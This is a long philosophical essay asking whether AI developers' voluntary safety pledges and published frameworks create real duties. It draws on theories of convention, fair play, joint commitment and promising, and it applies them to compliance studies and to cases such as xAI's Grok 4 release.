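Marmor concedes that the rule of recognition does not explain why judges should follow it. The legal philosopher Julie Dickson took this as a reason to stop calling it a convention. On her definition, as reported in Jotwell, a rule is conventional only if people's reasons for following it include the fact that others do. She argued that officials' shared practice identifies what the law is but does not have to explain why they should apply it. In the first edition of his book, Hart had not claimed that it explained this.

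Dyrda agrees and adds that if a convention need not give anyone a reason to follow it, then "if you want to play chess, play chess" has no more content than "if you want to take a bath, take one". He prefers Searle's usage, in which it is a rule of chess that checkmate wins and a convention that the king is taller than a pawn.

Marmor gives part of an answer in his reply to a different critic. He writes that "I do it because everybody else does" is rarely a sensible reason for anything, and that even drivers keep right because they want to avoid collisions. A rule is conventional when the reason for following it depends partly, and from the start, on other people following it too. He contrasts this with a factory's reason not to dump waste in a river, which doesn't come from what other factories do, though it may lapse if they have already ruined the river.

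Holding back a dangerous AI model is more like keeping waste out of the river than like driving on the right, because the reason for doing it does not depend on other companies having frameworks.

Dickson's objection therefore doesn't affect Marmor's conclusion about duty. If anything, she attributes less to a shared practice than he does. Her argument suggests that phrases like "industry norm" need care. Twelve companies' frameworks are good evidence of what those companies regard as a safety framework, but they do not explain why a thirteenth company should have one.

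### Ordinary rules with a name attached

The philosophers Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks attack the distinction in another way. Searle writes constitutive rules in the form "X counts as Y", as in "certain pieces of paper count as money". Guala and Hindriks argue that such a rule can always be replaced by ordinary rules about what to do, and that the Y term is only a convenient name. Instead of saying that the paper counts as money, one could tell people to accept it in payment for goods. From this they argue that institutions are solutions to coordination problems after all.

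Ludwig similarly thinks that constitutive rules are not a special type of rule, and that any rule can be constitutive of something. For example, Robert's Rules of Order only bring order to a meeting, which people could hold without them. But if someone defines a "parliamentary meeting" as one that follows Robert's Rules, the same rules become constitutive of parliamentary meetings. Marmor himself doubted in 1998 that constitutive and regulative rules were separate types, and conceded that all rules might perform both functions.

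If Guala and Hindriks are right, the fact that a rule is written as a definition does not show that it imposes no duty. But turning the definition into an instruction does not show that anyone has to follow it. A shop may follow the instruction "Accept this paper in payment" because it would lose its customers if it refused, which is a good reason to accept the paper but not a duty. So the second step of Marmor's argument still holds, because a rule written as an instruction, like one written as a definition, may not explain why anyone should adopt it.

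### Practices that nobody can leave

A critic might say that the argument seems plausible only because chess players can stop playing. The philosopher David Enoch considered a much harder case in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He argued against philosophers who try to derive morality, or at least some requirements on how to act, from what it is to be an agent, someone who acts for reasons. Roughly, they claim that acting has a built-in aim, as chess has checkmate, so anyone who acts is already subject to certain standards.

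Enoch imagined somebody who is unmoved by this. This person says that if being an agent means having that aim, he would rather be a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent but lacks the aim. Persuading him would take a reason to be an agent, and the definition of agency cannot provide one. This is Marmor's point about joining a practice, applied to action itself.

Defenders of the view replied that nobody can leave agency the way one can leave a game, since only an agent can ask for a reason to be one. Enoch answered that being unable to leave an activity does not give anyone a reason to respect its standards. Suppose a man wakes up in a chess match that he can neither finish nor abandon. He may still wonder why he should try to win.

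Enoch's argument in this exchange seems stronger for ordinary social practices. Other people can impose a role on someone without her agreement. Ludwig gives the example of a prisoner of war, who has that status whether or not he accepts it. Ludwig notes that nobody presumes the prisoner will carry out the role willingly, so his captors rely on coercion. They can punish him severely for ignoring their rules, but their power to do so does not show that he ought to obey.

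Publishing a safety framework is much easier to avoid, and several of the Seoul signatories avoided it. Some governments have since passed laws requiring certain developers to publish one, but that obligation comes from the law rather than the convention.

### Sorting the clauses of a framework

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, shows how definitions and instructions work together. The table paraphrases five of its clauses.

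| Clause | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Defines a term |
| A model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Defines a term |
| A "High" model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it is deployed | Requires action |
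| OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, after an internal safety group has given its recommendation | Requires a review and gives the leadership a power |
| If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, after publicly acknowledging that it is doing so | Permits a change and requires an announcement |

The last two clauses do not fit neatly into either group. Statutes contain similar mixtures. Green finds that one section of a British criminal justice act limits a power, while another only defines "qualifying offender". He doubts that the definition is a norm at all, because it serves to fill in other provisions that do impose duties.

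OpenAI's definitions also help determine what it must do. Guala and Hindriks would combine the definition of "High" with the clause about safeguards to get a rule that doesn't need the word "High": do not deploy a model that gives novices this much help until the safeguards are good enough. If OpenAI redefined "High" to cover only models that help novices create entirely new threats, fewer models would need safeguards. The sentence containing "must" would stay the same, so someone who checked only the sentences that require action would miss the change.

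The word "must" does not establish that OpenAI has a duty. The rule that a bishop must move diagonally applies only to people playing chess. On Marmor's account, the clause about safeguards specifies what following the framework involves, and OpenAI needs some further reason to follow it. One possible reason is that publishing the framework amounted to a promise. Searle thought that promising was itself a practice with constitutive rules.

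The comparison with chess has limits. A safety framework is more like traffic law than a game because it serves a purpose that existed before it. People can see that helping someone start an epidemic is wrong without knowing the framework's rules.

A framework also differs from both because one company writes it. Dyrda notes that Marmor divides constitutive rules into social conventions and rules that an institution enacts, and a company's framework belongs with the enacted rules. The wider custom of publishing frameworks may be a convention, but OpenAI decides the contents of its own. The company is like someone playing solitaire by her own rules. If she breaks them, she has cheated, but nobody else has grounds to complain unless she gave them a stake in the game.

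### A developer with no framework

Suppose a developer has signed no pledge and published no framework, and no law requires it to do either. Marmor's argument implies that other companies' frameworks do not, by themselves, give it a duty to write one. It also cannot breach their thresholds, just as a spectator cannot be offside. Critics may be right that it ignores industry practice, but they need another premise to show that it has done something wrong.

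The argument allows that a developer without a safety framework can still act wrongly by releasing a model. A man who has never played soccer breaks no rule of the game by kicking a stranger in the shin, but the kick is still wrong. Similarly, if it is wrong to expose the public to a serious risk of a biological attack, it is wrong for a company without a framework too. Such a company might even be more likely to create that risk, since it may never have decided what to test for.

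That prior duty could require much of what a good framework contains, including testing models before release and deciding which results would be bad enough to prevent it. But a developer could fulfil the duty by testing its models carefully and holding back the dangerous ones, without publishing a framework, unless it also owes the public an account of the risks.

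## Duties between participants in a shared practice

In the arguments so far, duties come mainly from something other than convention. A driver must keep right because she already had a duty not to endanger people, and a referee must award the penalty because she is refereeing. If a practice could itself create a new duty, AI companies might owe each other something simply because they treat each other as owing it.

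### Monti's puzzle

The legal philosopher Ezequiel Monti, in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?* (2023), explains why this seems impossible:

1. Suppose someone has a duty to do something because a convention requires it.
2. The convention alone gives her no reason to do it, because there is nothing valuable about conforming to conventions as such.
3. So she must already have had some other duty, and following the convention must be a way of fulfilling it.
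4. In that case, the convention has not created a duty. It has only affected what her earlier duty requires.

The convention of driving on one side of the road fits this pattern, and so does a ceremony. If everyone understands standing up as a way to honour the president, then standing up honours her, but only someone who already had a reason to honour her has a reason to stand.

Monti accepts that many conventions create duties because they help people coordinate, but doubts that this explains every convention. If it did, a habit would create the same duty, since a habit is just as predictable. Yet some patterns of behaviour seem to become obligatory only once people start demanding them of each other.

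Another common explanation is that people make plans expecting others to conform, and suffer if those others don't, but this doesn't fully explain the duty. If it did, someone could free herself from a convention by announcing that she was going to ignore it, and a developer could escape an industry practice by giving fair warning. Most conventions don't allow this.

### How demands could create a duty

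Monti holds that a person is obliged to do something if someone else can appropriately demand it of her, and blame her if she fails without an excuse. His idea of a convention, adapted from Hart, also involves demands: most members of a group regularly do something, hold each other accountable for doing it, and believe they are accountable partly for that reason. A book club whose members all turn up at eight would not have a convention in this sense unless they also complained about latecomers.

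His main example is an apartment building where the residents don't host parties after 8 p.m. Nobody in authority made the rule, and there is nothing special about eight o'clock. One night the narrator goes downstairs and tells his neighbour Ann to end a noisy party. Two months later he plans a birthday party for his niece, and Ann reminds him of the rule. Monti argues that he now has a duty to follow it:

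1. By demanding that Ann stop, he treated her as accountable to him.
2. The neighbours have equal standing, so if he can make this demand of her, she can make it of him in similar circumstances.
3. He therefore cannot object to her demand without undermining his own.
4. If there is nothing he can object to, her demand is appropriate, which is what it means for him to have an obligation.

The argument doesn't rely on an earlier duty to end parties at eight, but it does need two qualifications. For it to work, people must appeal to the practice itself, though they may give other reasons too. The narrator once stopped Ann from beating her dog because the dog was suffering, not because of any rule of the building. His demand was justified or not on its own merits, so making it gave him no new duty.

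Participants in a shared practice have a duty to meet the demands they make of one another only if it is also valuable for them to be accountable in this way. Otherwise, people who demanded that their neighbours return escaped slaves would acquire a duty to return slaves themselves. When a practice is vicious, its participants should all give up the demands.

### Objections to Monti's account

Given this last qualification, one could object that the value of the practice creates the duties by itself. Monti replies that the participants must also have made demands of each other. In his example, Ann cannot require her neighbours to keep flowers on their balconies merely because it would be good if they were accountable for doing so, but she can once the residents have spent some time demanding flowers of each other.

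It is then unclear how such a practice could begin, since the first person to demand flowers demands something nobody owes her. Monti concedes that this first demand is inappropriate. But the person making it may still have good reason to do so, and her neighbours can take it as an invitation to build something worthwhile.

Another objection is that people often have different roles. Monti imagines a valley where the houses on the high ground must be quiet at night and those on the low ground by day. A woman on the low ground demands silence at night but never asks anyone to be quiet by day, so she seems to have no duty to be quiet by day herself. Monti answers that the two rules form a package, because the value of each depends on the other. By holding her neighbours to their rule, she becomes accountable for following hers. He admits this part of the theory needs more work.

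Monti thinks that being accountable to someone itself gives us a reason to do what they can properly demand, because doing so is part of respecting them. He rejects the view, which some philosophers would hold, that a demand can be appropriate only if there was already a reason to do the thing demanded.

The step from "he cannot object" to "her demand is appropriate" seems the weakest. A hypocrite cannot reasonably complain when someone accuses him of the fault he most often criticises in others, but his hypocrisy doesn't make the accusation true. A third resident, who had never minded the parties, might say that Ann and the narrator had both invented the rule. The argument best supports a duty that the two of them owe each other.

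If Monti is right, a developer's duties to other developers depend more on the demands it makes of them than on whether it has signed a pledge. A company that tells a rival it should have published its safety tests, because that is what developers do, becomes accountable to that rival for publishing its own, whether or not it has signed a pledge. A signatory that has never made a demand of this kind may have no such duty, although Monti would probably also count a public readiness to make one. A developer that stays out of these exchanges has no duty of this kind.

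Developers would also owe these duties to one another. A framework places no requirements on the public, so developers have nothing to demand of the public in return. The people whom a dangerous model might kill are not participants in the arrangement.

### Fair play

In 1955 Hart suggested another way a practice could create duties. He argued that people who restrict their own liberty under common rules have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), adding that a person has such a duty only if the scheme is fair and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits or taken advantage of its opportunities. A tenant who cooks every night in a shared kitchen, for example, should take his turn at cleaning it.

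Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fairness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to run it by playing records, telling stories and reading the news. One man has sometimes opened his window to listen and has enjoyed it. Nozick thought this man does not have to give up his day when his turn comes, because people cannot put someone in their debt by giving him things he never asked for. Rawls's requirement that people accept the benefits voluntarily meets part of this objection, but it is hard to say whether opening a window counts as accepting them.

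Monti raises a different objection, that fairness doesn't explain why a person must do the particular thing the rules require. In his example, neighbours clean a park together one Sunday a month. An artist who loves the park prefers to play football on Sundays, so he decorates the neighbourhood in return. This is a greater sacrifice than cleaning would be, and everyone is delighted with the result, but some neighbours still resent his absence. They may be right that he ought to clean the park, but the reason can't be that he has given nothing back.

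A shared safety practice can benefit an AI company by building public trust and lowering the risk of a disaster that would discredit the whole industry. A signatory that cites its pledge to win customers or lobby a government has taken advantage of the practice, so it would be unfair for it to leave the burdens to other signatories.

A company that never signed is more like someone who receives a benefit without asking for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a safety framework. They may gain from the public's trust in AI without having sought it. They may also win customers while more careful rivals wait, as the faster company does in a prisoner's dilemma. This resembles free riding, but taking a slower competitor's customers is hardly the same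 as accepting a benefit that the competitor offered.

Fair play also requires common rules that restrict what people do. A company's fair share is difficult to work out when each company chooses its own thresholds and could set them so high that they never restrict what it does. A company might also prefer to contribute in another way, such as by giving away its safety research.

### Joint commitment

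Margaret Gilbert, who criticised Lewis's account of norms, thinks people can create obligations by committing themselves together. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk. If one of them strides ahead without a word, the other can rebuke him. If one wants to go home, he needs his companion's agreement, or at least an understanding that either may leave.

According to Gilbert, when two people walk together, each has openly shown that he is ready to commit himself with the other to doing so, and both know it. The resulting commitment belongs to the pair, so neither can cancel it alone, and each owes it to the other to do his part. She doesn't regard this as a moral obligation in the usual sense. It can arise from an agreement made under pressure or a plan to do something wrong, though a person may then have an overriding reason to break it.

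On Gilbert's view, the walkers can rebuke each other because they are already committed, whereas Monti's neighbours become accountable by making demands. Gilbert also doesn't require the arrangement to be valuable.

The Seoul pledge is the AI companies' best candidate for a joint commitment, because sixteen organisations agreed to the same text. If they were committing themselves together, Mistral owed the other signatories the framework it had pledged, and Anthropic or Samsung could have complained on its own behalf when Mistral did not produce one. An organisation that never signed would owe them nothing, because it never showed that it was ready to join.

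But agreeing to the same text does not make a commitment joint. Suppose sixteen smokers sign a newspaper notice saying that each will quit. A smoker who relapses has broken his resolution, but he did not need the other fifteen's permission to smoke. The Seoul text seems closer to this notice than to a joint commitment, because each organisation may change its approach without the others' consent, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

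### Respect for other people's commitments

Laura Valentini's theory is the most promising basis for the view that a practice can bind a company that never joined it. On her account, a social norm exists when people accept a rule, meaning they believe people ought to follow it and intend it as a general standard. People can accept a rule even if they often break it. In *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini argues that others should obey such a norm if it expresses people's authentic and morally permissible commitments and obeying it is not too burdensome.

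Klosko, in *Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, recounts the example of Abel, who takes off his shoes when he enters a Hindu temple. The reasons people give for the practice don't persuade him, but he can see that they care deeply about it, so he follows it out of respect for them. He has not promised to do so, and he need not have benefited from the practice or demanded that anyone else follow it.

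This does not avoid Monti's puzzle, and Valentini herself says that the moral force of norms comes from a prior duty to respect people's commitments. The convention shows what that duty requires, as it does for drivers. But this duty is so general that it could apply to almost any norm people care about.

Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that there is such a general duty and that Valentini's conditions for it are informative. The case of AI gives some support to both doubts. Some people are deeply committed to publishing powerful models so that anyone can use them, and others to preventing anyone from building them. A developer cannot do what both groups want, and the words "authentic", "permissible" and "too costly" leave much of the choice between them to whoever applies the conditions.

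If Valentini is right, a company adds its own commitment to those that support the norm if it signs a pledge sincerely, but not if it signs for publicity. A company that never signs is in Abel's position. If many researchers, employees and members of the public were sincerely committed to a norm that developers should publish their safety tests, a new developer would have some duty to publish, because a report costs little compared with training a model.

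The theory has more trouble with the decision to hold back a valuable model, which might cost a company billions. That is too much to ask out of respect for other people's convictions. The main reason to hold the model back is to protect the people it could harm. If it could help someone start an epidemic, the people who might die matter more than the feelings of those who support the norm.

### Do companies keep the White House commitments?

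Whether any of these duties exists in the AI industry depends partly on how companies behave. In Monti's sense, there is a convention only if developers regularly comply, criticise those who don't, and accept that others can criticise them too. One sign of acceptance is that a company accused of a lapse offers an excuse instead of saying that its conduct is nobody else's business.

The most thorough evidence about compliance comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who examined all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 items and gave each company a point for every item that its own public documents showed it had fulfilled. They counted only what they found by the end of 2024.

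The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13.3%. The results for individual items varied even more.

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
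| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, which is impossible with eleven zeros and a top score of two-thirds. The next lowest average, 34.4%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that produce either.

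A zero in this study does not prove a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their compliance, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues also scored each company on its flagship model, although some of those models may have been too weak for the commitments to cover. They were more lenient elsewhere, giving credit for helpful steps even when a company did other things that undermined them. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though it encrypts messages in a way that prevents it from detecting child abuse.

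Two of the researchers scored every item independently, and they agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgments before discussing the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. If two people with the same rubric disagree a quarter of the time, companies will find it hard to hold each other to those commitments.

The study also cannot show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

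Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes safety guidance, took the top six places. That could be because they influence one another, as one would expect in a shared practice. But they are also among the largest and most advanced developers, with more staff to write reports.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues looked at the twelve published safety frameworks instead. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a developer finds, analyses and deals with risks, and who makes and checks the decisions.

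Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that copied the best passage on each point from its competitors would have scored 54%, so every company could have made better promises by borrowing from the others.

The scores measure what each company's framework contains, not whether the company follows it, so a company could score well for a framework that it ignored. The researchers checked whether a framework contained a commitment but did not judge the commitment's quality, so even a dangerously high threshold could earn marks. The scores also depend on judgment and on a standard that the researchers call aspirational. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

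The study is more useful as evidence of how easily anyone could hold a developer to its framework. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing development. Every developer scored below 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic and G42 did promise their staff a way to report breaches anonymously.

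### What compliance can reveal about duty

A company's compliance score does not show whether it had a duty to comply. People often break promises, so a company with a low score may still have made one. A company can also score well by doing what it would have done anyway. All sixteen White House signatories described what their models could do, for example, but a company that wants customers would do that without a commitment.

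The scores are more useful for judging whether there is a convention in Monti's sense, because he requires most of the group to comply regularly. Publishing a description of a model's abilities meets that requirement. Testing for every listed risk appears not to, since public evidence shows only two of the sixteen companies doing it. Low compliance matters less for Valentini, because people can accept a norm and still break it. Gilbert's account depends on what the companies expressed when they signed, which later scores cannot change.

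Even perfect compliance would not show whether companies regard a commitment as a duty or follow it out of habit. To find out, one has to look at what happens when a company falls short.

### Lapses, criticism and excuses

The clearest lapses under the Seoul commitments are the six missing frameworks, including Mistral's. These six signatories had committed to publish a framework by a set date and did not, so identifying the lapses doesn't require interpreting vague wording.

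xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 was a different sort of lapse. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. They add that Grok 4's abilities in cyber tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, which came out the following month, no longer contained those thresholds.

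Researchers at competing companies criticised xAI's release of Grok 4. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but he called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless and said it broke with what other major developers did. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August.

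Marks's two complaints match the distinction in Monti's story about the dog. When he calls the release reckless, he appeals to the danger, which would be a reason for caution even if no other developer published anything. When he says it departed from what other developers do, he appeals to the practice, and only that kind of complaint can create a duty in the way Monti describes. But Barak and Marks were speaking for themselves. If their complaints made anyone accountable, it was the two of them, and neither decides alone when his employer releases a model.

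Google faced a similar accusation over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card. It said it considered the release experimental. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers had checked the model. Whether Google was right is debatable, since the Seoul text calls for public transparency but sets no deadline for publishing results after a release.

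In its replies, Google offered an excuse for the delay and denied that it had broken the pledge, but it did not say that a voluntary pledge gave nobody a right to complain. People who believe they have an obligation tend to respond this way, but companies that only want to avoid bad publicity do too. The replies are therefore weak evidence of what Google believed. Google was also answering legislators, who are not participants in the practice, so their complaints do little to show that developers hold one another accountable.

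The frameworks suggest that developers often treat a rival's lapse more as a reason to relax their own safeguards than as grounds for complaint. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider how much its model would add to the risk that competitors already pose. The version of Anthropic's policy that they assessed allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, much as OpenAI's does. Such clauses are compatible with fair play, since the duty to do one's share usually weakens when others stop doing theirs. But in Monti's apartment building, a resident who heard a party at eleven o'clock would knock on the door to complain, rather than take it as permission to throw his own.

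Developers also have no established place to make complaints. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Tony Rost (2026) found no forum before which the laboratories must justify their safety decisions under their voluntary commitments. His assessment relies on one analyst's judgment, but the signatories plainly set up no such forum at Seoul. Without one, much of the criticism is left to journalists, legislators and individual researchers. A standing meeting at which companies had to explain late reports to one another would take little effort, and any company that demanded an explanation there would give the others standing to demand the same of it.

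## Adopting a commitment as making a promise

Promising is the strongest example of a practice that creates duties. A woman who promises to feed her neighbour's cat deliberately takes on a new duty. If safety pledges are promises, an AI company that makes one would be bound because it gave its word, whether or not AI companies share a convention or make demands of one another.

### Searle's derivation

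Philosophers have often held, following Hume, that facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), John Searle offered promising as a counterexample:

1. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
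5. So Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle added premises to connect the steps. Jones's words count as a promise only under the right conditions, which include, for example, that he is speaking seriously and not acting in a play. The step from 2 to 3 relies on the definition of promising as undertaking an obligation. The last two steps hold only if other things are equal, because Smith might release Jones from the promise. Searle claimed that these premises describe promising, which has constitutive rules as chess does, and that none of them is a moral judgment.

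R. M. Hare replied in *The Promising Game* (1964) that one of Searle's premises, the rule that people who say "I promise" place themselves under an obligation, is ambiguous. It could be a report of how a society uses those words. An anthropologist could accept that report and conclude that Jones has an obligation by the society's rules, without thinking that Jones ought to pay. To reach Searle's conclusion that he ought to pay, one has to accept the rule oneself, which Hare thought meant accepting a moral principle.

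Hare seems right that the duty to keep promises depends on more than the meaning of the word "promise", which Searle thought was enough. A definition of duelling might include the rule that a gentleman must fight when challenged, but a man who understood the definition could still refuse. Hare's reply resembles Marmor's argument that the rules of a game cannot oblige anyone to play.

A company that has made a pledge is in a weaker position than the anthropologist to claim that it never accepted the rule about promises, because it wrote "we commit" to get readers to apply that rule and trust the company. Showing that the company has a duty still requires a moral principle, and John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon proposed different ones.

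### Rawls on practices and the acts within them

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. A legislator can defend punishing thieves by arguing that it reduces theft. A judge who sends a particular man to prison has to justify it by showing that he stole something. She may not imprison an innocent man to discourage others.

Rawls thought promising worked like a game with rules. A batter cannot ask for a fourth strike because it would make this particular game more exciting. Promising is useful because it lets people make plans that depend on each other, and it would lose that use if people could reconsider, when the time came, whether keeping their promises would be best overall.

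Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model above a certain threshold. One of its models crosses the threshold, and the executives decide that releasing it would do more good than harm, because a rival is about to release something worse. On Rawls's view, this argument can't justify breaking the promise, though it might have justified making a different one, with an exception for reckless rivals, as in OpenAI's framework. The practice of promising does allow some excuses. Few people would blame a man who missed a lunch he had promised to attend because he was driving an injured child to hospital. Similarly, a company could break its promise if doing so would avert a disaster, but not if it expected only a small net benefit.

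In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls used his principle of fair play to explain why anyone should follow the rules of promising. As *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* explains, he thought that people accept the benefits of promising whenever they make a promise, so doing their share means keeping it. Rawls's account meets Hare's objection because he states the moral principle openly. It also fits a company that makes a pledge to seem trustworthy.

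### Scanlon's assurance principle

Scanlon thinks the duty to keep a promise does not depend on a social practice of promising. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines two strangers, a man and a woman, on opposite sides of a river. The man's spear has landed on her side, and her boomerang has landed on his. They share no language and, as far as either knows, no custom of promising. The man leads her to expect that he will return the boomerang if she throws back the spear, so she throws it back. If he then walks off with both, he has wronged her.

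Scanlon calls the principle that explains this Principle F, for fidelity. Under it, a person A must do X, unless there is some special justification for not doing it or the other person, B, consents, when:

1. A freely and deliberately leads B to expect A to do X unless B agrees otherwise;
2. A knows that B wants assurance about this;
3. A is trying to give that assurance, and has good reason to think the attempt has succeeded;
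4. B knows all this about A's beliefs and intentions;
5. A wants B to know it, and knows that B does;
6. B knows that too.

The last three conditions mean that everything is in the open between them. A stranger who overhears the conversation and makes plans around it may be disappointed, but A has promised him nothing.

Scanlon also defends a weaker duty for people who lead others to rely on them without promising anything. They must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss that their change of mind would cause, and a timely warning is often enough. A company revising its framework might satisfy this duty by giving six months' notice, but if it had made a promise, it would still need the consent of whoever received it.

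Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003) that Scanlon's account is circular. B can feel assured only if A seems to have a reason to do X even when X becomes inconvenient. Normally that reason is the duty created by A's promise. But under Scanlon's principle, A has no duty until B feels assured. They concluded that explaining why promises bind requires a social practice after all.

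A company with a poor record gives little assurance, so it may not meet the third condition. A company that nobody believes would then owe less than one that people trust. That seems wrong, because most of us think a notorious liar who makes a promise ought to keep it. Rawls's account handles this case better, because the liar has used the practice of promising whether or not anyone believes him.

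### Who could hold a company to its word

Margaret Gilbert and Stephen Darwall object that accounts like Scanlon's explain why breaking a promise is wrong but not whom it wrongs. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* applies the objection to Rawls too. In its example, I break a promise to take you to the shops. I have wronged you if I made the promise to you, but your sister if I made it to her, even though what I failed to do is the same in both cases.

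The paper's answer is that people who take part in a cooperative practice owe a contribution because they benefit from it, and have a claim to the benefits its rules give them because they contribute. The rules of promising entitle the person who receives a promise to its benefit, so breaking the promise denies her that benefit. Seana Shiffrin objects instead that such accounts treat promises between strangers as typical and neglect the role of promises in close relationships. This objection matters less for AI companies, which make their pledges mostly to strangers.

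Voluntary safety commitments rarely name a promisee. Governments are the most obvious candidates, since they sought the pledges and announced them. If the American government was the promisee of the 2023 White House commitments, a later president could release the companies from them. That might not release them from everything, because the Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that, in the text archived by AGORA, repeats the eight White House items almost in full. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul text, so they might have their own claims.

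A government relies on a pledge if it holds off regulating because of the pledge. Outlook India described the accord that Donald Trump secured from AI companies in September 2026 as an alternative to immediate regulation. But Trump already opposed strict regulation, so the accord may not have changed his plans.

Customers have a claim if a company offered the pledge to reassure them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave some evidence that the 2026 accord was meant to do this when he said the companies wanted to "give the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A hospital that chose an AI system because its maker had pledged outside audits would have relied on the pledge. The hospital could release the maker from its obligation to the hospital, but not from its obligations to anyone else.

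An engineer who took a job because of a company's safety framework may have relied on it more than any customer did. That reliance alone would not make the framework a promise to her, just as a promise between two people is not made to a stranger who overhears it. If the company had pointed to the framework while recruiting her, she would have a much better case that it had made her a promise.

A company's rivals could be promisees too, because it may be willing to slow down only if they do. But a promisee can release whoever made the promise. If rivals were the only promisees, they could all agree to drop their safeguards without breaking a promise, even if that put the people those safeguards protect at risk.

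The public has the most at stake but is the hardest promisee to fit into Scanlon's account. His second condition is easy to meet. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the accord, which Outlook India cites, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But many of the people whom a dangerous model could harm have never heard of the pledges, so they lack the mutual knowledge that his account also requires. The public also can't meet to release a company from its pledge. This is a smaller difficulty, because a son who promised his dying father to keep the farm can't be released after his father's death either, and he still made a promise.

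Companies most plausibly make these pledges to governments for the public's benefit, and also to customers or employees when they repeat the pledges to win those groups' trust. As the sister in the shopping example shows, the person who receives a promise need not be the person it benefits. If companies make the pledges to governments, the public may have a good deal to lose from a breach but be unable to stop the government from excusing it.

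A pledge can bind an organisation even if none of these promisees has acted on it. A son who promises his mother that he will call when he lands owes her the call even if she does nothing differently because of the promise, since she wanted the assurance and he gave it.

### Can a company promise?

Scanlon's conditions involve beliefs and intentions, and a company has no mind. Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can still have intentions, because its lines of authority and its rules about which decisions count as the company's turn the acts of directors and managers into its own. Manuel Velasquez disagreed in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), arguing that moral responsibility belongs to the people who act.

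If only people can promise, a safety pledge binds the executives who made it but not their successors, who promised nothing. This is hard to reconcile with how people deal with companies. A bank that lent a company money would not accept the excuse that only the last finance director had promised to repay it. The law also requires repayment, so the example does not prove that companies have moral duties, but it does show that people can tell when a company has given its word. They usually ask whether the person who spoke for the company had the authority to do so. A chief executive who signs a pledge at the White House normally has that authority, while a researcher posting on social media does not.

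### Promises, intentions and beliefs

A company might publish any of these sentences:

- "We believe developers should have outside audits."
- "We intend to have an outside audit."
- "You can count on us to have an outside audit by June."

A company that says it believes in audits and never has one may be a hypocrite, but it has not broken its word. A company that says it intends to have an audit must mean it at the time. It may later change its mind, though it might owe a warning to anyone who was relying on the plan. Only a promise to have an audit by the end of June invites people to depend on it. If June passes without an audit, the company needs a release from that promise or an excuse.

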